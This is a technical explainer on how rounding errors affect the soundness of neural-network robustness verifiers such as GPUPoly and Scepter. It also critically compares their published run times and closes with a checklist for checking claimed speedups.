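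They also prove that interval arithmetic covers the network's result if the verifier adds the terms in the same order as the network, but can fail if the orders differ. Sorting the terms doesn't solve the problem, since neither increasing nor decreasing order always gives the smallest result. They suggest that finding the order that does is probably NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

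The failure still occurs with Miné's widening. For example, a network that adds nine ones to 16,777,216, one at a time, gets 16,777,216 because rounding discards each 1. A verifier that adds the ones first and uses GPUPoly's rules gets the interval [16,777,222, 16,777,228], whose lower bound is 6 above the network's result.

This conflicts with Müller and colleagues' claim that GPUPoly captures the results of all rounding modes and execution orders. Murray assumes their claim about order without testing it. The widening covers other orders in many cases, as the earlier table shows, but the counterexample rules out a general guarantee.

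Precision is a more common problem than order, because most networks run in single precision. ERAN, the framework that includes GPUPoly, always passes it weights and inputs in double precision, so GPUPoly's widening matches a network that also runs in double precision. Murray measured the effect of covering single precision instead, using five fully connected networks with 8 to 12 hidden layers. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and GPUPoly proves robust.

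| Network | Double-precision analysis, double-precision network | Double-precision analysis, widened for single precision | Single-precision analysis, single-precision network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

In double precision, widening the bounds to cover rounding error loses no proofs. GPUPoly gave the same verdict on every image when Murray switched the widening off. In single precision, the widening loses nearly all proofs on four of the five networks, because the interval widths grow through the layers.

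The middle column comes from a modified GPUPoly that computes in double precision but widens each product by the rounding error of single precision. It overstates how many images GPUPoly could verify in single precision, since it doesn't fully account for the rounding of additions or of the input. Even so, the modified version verifies less than a tenth as many images as the double-precision version on two networks. These networks are deep and narrow, and their training favoured a different certification method, so the losses may be smaller on others.

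### The choices open to a user

Running an ordinary verifier in double instead of single precision reduces the rounding error of each operation by a factor of 2^29, or about 540 million. False proofs caused by the verifier's own rounding become unlikely but remain possible, and the bounds are still not guaranteed to hold for a network that runs in single precision.

Running the network in double precision as well brings the two computations much closer. Combined with GPUPoly's intervals, this gives a guarantee for a network that adds in the same order as the verifier, and no proofs were lost in Murray's tests. Inference is slower, though, and the verifier needs more memory. Each interval takes 16 bytes instead of 8, so the full analysis of ResNet18 would need about 106 GB for its coefficients instead of 53 GB.

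A user can allow for rounding error with a safety margin, either by verifying a slightly larger ε than necessary or by accepting a proof only if the lower bound exceeds some threshold. Jia and Rinard warn that neither gives a guarantee. In one of their successful attacks, the score difference was still 3.2 × 10^−4 before the random changes began, so a threshold of 10^−4 would not have excluded it. An attacker can also multiply all the scores by a large constant, which makes any fixed threshold meaningless.

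A margin does give a guarantee if it comes from a proven limit on the rounding error. In a sum of n products, each term goes through at most n roundings, one for its multiplication and up to n − 1 for the additions. Leaving aside overflow and numbers extremely close to zero, this gives

```
|computed − exact|  ≤  ((1 + u)^n − 1) · (sum of the absolute values of the products)
```

where u is 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−53 in double precision. This limit is the same for every order of additions. In the sum of nine ones and 16,777,216, it allows an error of about 10, enough to include the result that the intervals missed. With 3,072 terms, the factor in front is about 0.0002 in single precision. In half precision, where u is 2^−11, it exceeds 1 and the limit is useless.

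Murray applies such limits layer by layer to bound the total deviation of the scores anywhere in the region, then subtracts this bound from the margin. In single precision, the subtraction lowered the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST, and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a double-precision run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%.

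In principle, a user could subtract the same deviation from a lower bound computed by back-substitution. Murray's theory covers fully connected ReLU networks under standard rounding rules. It does not cover special hardware kernels or fused operations, which perform a multiplication and an addition with a single rounding.

Interval arithmetic with directed rounding fully protects against rounding in the verifier. With widening, it also covers a network that runs in the same precision and adds in the same order. Relying on this means keeping the library, hardware and batch size fixed, because changing any of them can change the order. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which ways of running the network a verifier's results cover.

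Jia and Rinard also suggest quantising the network so that its rounding errors can be removed. If all activations are multiples of a number s0 and all weights are multiples of s1, every exact sum of products is a multiple of s0·s1. When this spacing is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition or the hardware. The verifier then has to model the quantised network, a problem researchers had studied much less than ordinary verification when Jia and Rinard wrote.

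## Comparing verifiers by their published results

A published run time depends on how many neurons the verifier skipped, how far back it carried each pass, how many images it processed together and whether it protected the bounds against rounding errors. It also depends on the network, ε and the hardware. GPUPoly's results from 2021 and Scepter's from November 2026 show how much these choices matter.

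### GPUPoly's tests in 2021

Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on 16 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using one Nvidia Tesla V100 with 16 GB of memory. The smallest network had 3,010 neurons and the largest, a ResNet34, had about 968,000. For each network, they took images from the test set, excluded those the network misclassified, and counted how many of the rest GPUPoly proved robust. They reported the median time per image.

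GPUPoly's results on the large residual networks differ widely. On the PGD-trained ResNet18, it took a median of 397 seconds per image. On the DiffAI-trained ResNet34, which classified 356 of 1,000 images correctly, it proved 229 of those 356 robust, with a median time of 34.5 milliseconds.

The ResNet34 time in the abstract shows that GPUPoly can analyse a network with almost a million neurons, but this network misclassifies 64% of the images, so few users would want to deploy it. The ResNet18 time is more relevant to a user with an accurate network. At that rate, analysing the 823 images that ResNet18 classifies correctly takes 3.8 days on one GPU.

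### Against DeepPoly on a CPU

GPUPoly and the CPU version of DeepPoly verified the same number of images on the six smaller networks. GPUPoly was up to 68,000 times faster on those trained with DiffAI, but the speedup was much smaller on those trained normally.

The paper gives inconsistent speedups for the normally trained networks. The text reports a speedup of up to 250 times, but the reported times imply a speedup of about 900 times on the MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons (8.3 seconds against 9.06 milliseconds) and about 1,900 times on the CIFAR-10 network of the same shape. The figure in the text may come from an earlier draft, so the times are more reliable.

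The speedup of 68,000 times combines the change from CPU to GPU, better use of sparsity and early termination. In the first version of the paper, from 2020, GPUPoly did not yet skip stable neurons and was 35 to 170 times faster than DeepPoly on six networks of the same kinds. Early termination probably accounts for most of the remaining factor of at least 400, though part of it may come from reporting medians instead of averages.

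The CPU program was also a slow baseline. When Singh and colleagues ran DeepPoly on four CPU cores in 2026, Scepter was 87 times faster than ERAN, the framework that contains this program, and twice as fast as auto_LiRPA. auto_LiRPA was therefore roughly 40 times as fast as ERAN without a GPU. Some of the difference comes from the extra computation ERAN's DeepPoly does to keep its bounds sound despite rounding, which auto_LiRPA appears not to do. Even so, better software on the same processor would have provided a large part of GPUPoly's advantage in 2021.

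### Against CROWN-IBP and HBox

CROWN-IBP was faster than GPUPoly on the smaller networks in 2021 but less precise. The text and the table again disagree on the difference in speed on normally trained networks, which is over 2,000 times in the text but at most about 890 times according to the times in the table.

The comparison on residual networks is weaker evidence because Müller and colleagues used their own CROWN-IBP program, which processed one image at a time. In the 2026 tests by Singh and colleagues, auto_LiRPA's CROWN-IBP took 2.25 ms per image on a small convolutional network with batches of 10, and 0.23 ms with batches of 100. The whole batch took about 23 ms in both cases. If a single image also takes about 23 ms, processing images one at a time takes about a hundred times as long per image as using batches of 100 on this network. The difference should be smaller on a large residual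 network, where each image requires more computation, but the 2021 times for CROWN-IBP on such networks are still likely to be too high.

At a batch size of one, auto_LiRPA's CROWN-IBP and GPUPoly with skipping take similar times on DiffAI-trained residual networks. Singh and colleagues measured 246 ms for CROWN-IBP and 218 ms for GPUPoly on ResNet18, and 567 ms and 410 ms on ResNet34. GPUPoly does more work than CROWN-IBP in principle, but skipping removes almost all of the extra work on these networks.

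The 2020 version of the GPUPoly paper contains a different comparison, with HBox, a GPU verifier that represents sets of values as zonotopes. The table totals the results on the first 500 test images for each of 12 networks, counting only correctly classified images.

| Networks | ε | Images | Proved by HBox | Proved by GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 normally trained, fully connected or convolutional | 8/255 (MNIST), 1/500 (CIFAR-10) | 1,270 | 1 | 981 |
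| 2 PGD-trained, residual | 1/500 | 810 | 0 | 646 |
| 3 DiffAI-trained, convolutional | 3/10 (MNIST), 8/255 (CIFAR-10) | 945 | 691 | 706 |
| 4 DiffAI-trained, residual | 8/255 | 719 | 480 | 520 |

HBox verifies almost as many images as GPUPoly on the networks trained with DiffAI, but only one image out of 2,080 on the others. A test on DiffAI-trained networks alone would have made the two verifiers look almost equally precise, and HBox would have seemed the better choice because it is faster. On ResNet34, HBox took 16 seconds per image, while GPUPoly took 59 at the time.

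### Two times for ResNet34

Some published sources give a much longer time than 34.5 milliseconds. In the abstract for the MLSys conference in April 2021, Müller and colleagues wrote that GPUPoly proves the robustness of the same kind of network in about 22 seconds, 640 times longer. The university record of the proceedings paper and the description of the conference talk repeat the 22-second figure. The revised paper of May 2021 gives 34.5 ms, as does the abstract on their lab's website, which otherwise uses the conference wording.

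The 2020 version gives a third time, an average of 59 seconds. Comparing it with the revised paper shows how the results changed on the same type of GPU:

| Network | 2020 version, average | May 2021 version, median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 500, normal training | 0.08 s | 9.06 ms | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500, normal training | 0.11 s | 8.04 ms | 14 |
| ResNet18, PGD | 1,021 s | 397 s | 2.6 |
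| ResNet18, DiffAI | 26 s | 16.9 ms | 1,500 |
| ResNet34, DiffAI | 59 s | 34.5 ms | 1,700 |

In 2020, GPUPoly shortened the analysis of DiffAI-trained residual networks by stopping each back-substitution pass at the end of the first residual block it reached, because going further added little precision. On PGD-trained networks, stopping there lost too much precision, so every pass went back to the input. Early termination then replaced a fixed limit that still left tens of seconds of work.

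For the PGD-trained ResNet18, the ratio of 2.6 is close to the 2.7-fold speedup that skipping gave GPUPoly on the same type of network in 2026. Early termination may therefore explain most of the improvement there. Müller and colleagues wrote on their conference poster that GPUPoly has the same run time as DeepPoly on PGD-trained networks. They probably meant a full analysis on the GPU, because the CPU program had run for more than two hours per image on this ResNet18 when they stopped it.

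The change from 22 seconds to 34.5 milliseconds remains unexplained. The abstracts don't state whether 22 seconds is a mean or a median, or which images it covers. It may be the mean, and 34.5 ms the median, of similar runs. GPUPoly's times on DiffAI-trained networks have a long tail, and a few slow images would be enough to raise the mean that far. If a slow image took 492 seconds, as GPUPoly's full analysis of ResNet34 did in 2026, one slow image in 22 would raise the mean to about 22 seconds.

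Alternatively, the authors may have improved the program between writing the conference abstract and revising the paper. The poster already describes the combination of interval analysis and back-substitution, but it doesn't give that version's speed.

Verifying the 356 correctly classified images would take 12 seconds at 34.5 ms each, but more than two hours at a mean of 22 seconds.

The 2026 measurements don't settle the question either. Singh and colleagues measured 0.41 seconds for GPUPoly on ResNet34, 12 times the 2021 figure, even though they used a newer GPU and a much smaller ε. Scepter's interval analysis alone took 0.117 seconds on this network. The two teams may have timed different things. For example, only one may have included the transfer of the network to the GPU.

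### Scepter's measurements in 2026

Singh and colleagues tested Scepter on 44 networks, using an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. They classed 28 of the networks as small (fewer than 10,000 neurons), seven as medium (up to 100,000), seven as large (up to a million) and two as very large.

The table shows how many times faster Scepter was than the two older tools. Each entry is a geometric mean over the networks that both tools finished. The rows marked "skipping" refer to BoxPoly.

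| Analysis and compared tool | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, auto_LiRPA | 8.48 | 2.87 | 1.95 | 5.69 |
| DeepPoly, GPUPoly | 6.02 | 6.61 | 9.32 | 6.57 |
| Skipping, auto_LiRPA | 11.97 | 5.40 | 3.17 | 8.40 |
| Skipping, GPUPoly | 4.45 | 1.75 | 2.36 | 3.54 |

The overall means reflect small networks more than large ones, because 28 of the 41 networks behind the figure of 5.69 are small. Someone running DeepPoly on a network with several hundred thousand neurons can expect Scepter to be about twice as fast as auto_LiRPA.

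Dividing the speedups gives a rough comparison of the two older tools, since each failed on a few networks that the other finished. For full DeepPoly, GPUPoly is about 1.4 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on small networks, but auto_LiRPA is about 2.3 times as fast on medium networks and 4.8 times as fast on large ones. With skipping, GPUPoly is about 2.7, 3.1 and 1.3 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on small, medium and large networks, respectively.

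The small advantage of 1.3 on large networks also combines opposite results. With skipping, GPUPoly took half as long as auto_LiRPA on the DiffAI-trained ResNet18 and four times as long on the PGD-trained one. auto_LiRPA is therefore faster for an accurate large network, at least when rounding errors don't matter.

GPUPoly uses interval coefficients to account for rounding errors, which more than doubles its arithmetic. Scepter doesn't guarantee that its bounds hold under rounding, so this extra arithmetic could account for a factor of two or more of Scepter's advantage in every comparison between them.

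Batching also puts GPUPoly at a disadvantage, because most of the small networks ran in batches of 100 images and GPUPoly handles images one at a time. On the convolutional network with 3,604 neurons, extrapolating linearly from Scepter's times for batches of 10 and 100 gives about 4 ms for one image, whereas GPUPoly needs less than 1 ms. GPUPoly could therefore be faster for verifying a single image on a small network. The large networks ran with a batch size of one, so batching doesn't explain Scepter's lead on them.

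Scepter compares its own system with GPUPoly and auto_LiRPA. Gagandeep Singh co-wrote both the Scepter and GPUPoly papers, so GPUPoly is less likely to have been badly configured. Nobody from the auto_LiRPA team took part, so poor settings for that library would have been easier to miss.

A mean speedup computed only over networks that both tools finished leaves out those where either tool failed. IVAN, for example, completed DeepPoly on 26 small networks and on none of the larger ones, so Scepter's mean speedup of 22.3 over IVAN excludes the other 18 networks. A tool that fails on hard cases can therefore look better in such a mean than one that finishes them slowly.

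### ResNet50 and VGG-16

Scepter completed DeepPoly on two networks that were too large for every other DeepPoly program in the test, a ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 with 2.94 million neurons and a VGG-16 for ImageNet with 13.6 million. The VGG-16 has 14 times as many neurons as the ResNet34 that was the largest network any other program completed with DeepPoly. Singh and colleagues also give a factor of 153, which is for SkipPoly. Only Neuton had run that analysis before, and the largest network it completed had 88,544 neurons.

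Scepter's lead is smaller for the analyses that do less back-substitution. GPUPoly completed ResNet50 with skipping, though Scepter was 6.7 times faster. For CROWN-IBP on VGG-16, Scepter took 2.4 seconds per image and auto_LiRPA took 3.0. On a network of this size, the GPU spends most of its time on arithmetic, so removing the overhead between operations saves little time.

Singh and colleagues used very small values of ε in these tests, 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004, so these are about a hundredth and a fiftieth of a level. A region that small contains no other image whose pixels all have whole brightness levels. The runs show that full DeepPoly can run to completion on one GPU, but a proof at these values of ε is of little use against real perturbations.

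Singh and colleagues also tried α,β-CROWN on the two networks. It ran out of GPU memory on ResNet50 and exceeded the time limit on VGG-16. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 verification competition, so the ranking evidently doesn't show which tool can analyse the largest networks. The competition ranks complete verifiers, whose results depend on branch and bound and other techniques as well as on the speed of back-substitution.

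In the input-splitting test on Cersyve, 12 of the 36 problems were official competition instances, and the procedure solved all 12 whether Scepter or auto_LiRPA computed the bounds. A ranking by solved official instances would have shown a tie, although Scepter was more than three times faster on the problems that both solved.

### Checking a claimed run time

1. Find out how the network was trained and how many test images it classifies correctly. If the authors tested a PGD-trained and a certified version of the same architecture, use the PGD time to plan for an accurate network.
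2. Convert ε to brightness levels by multiplying it by 255, provided that pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the verifier skips stable neurons, its time at a small ε doesn't carry over to a larger one.
3. Divide the number of proofs by the number of all test images, including the misclassified ones. For GPUPoly on ResNet34, this gives 22.9%, not 64%. A time without a count of proofs shows only that the program finished.
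4. Check whether the time is per image or per batch, and whether all tools used the same batch size. For a single image, time one image directly, because a batch time divided by the batch size is too low.
5. Compare the GPU model and its memory with your own. If the baseline ran on a CPU, look for a faster CPU program before crediting the speedup to the GPU.
6. Look for the mean or a high percentile as well as the median. If the authors report only a median for a certified network, run a few hundred images yourself.
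7. Ask what the clock covered. Loading the network, compiling a specialised program and searching for the largest provable ε can each take longer than one analysis.
8. Check whether the bounds are sound in exact arithmetic only, against rounding in the verifier, or for the network as it runs. Two tools that give different guarantees don't do the same work.
9. Recompute the speedup from the reported times, and count the networks behind each mean. For a network that one tool failed to finish, look up whether it ran out of memory or out of time, since a longer time limit can fix only the latter.
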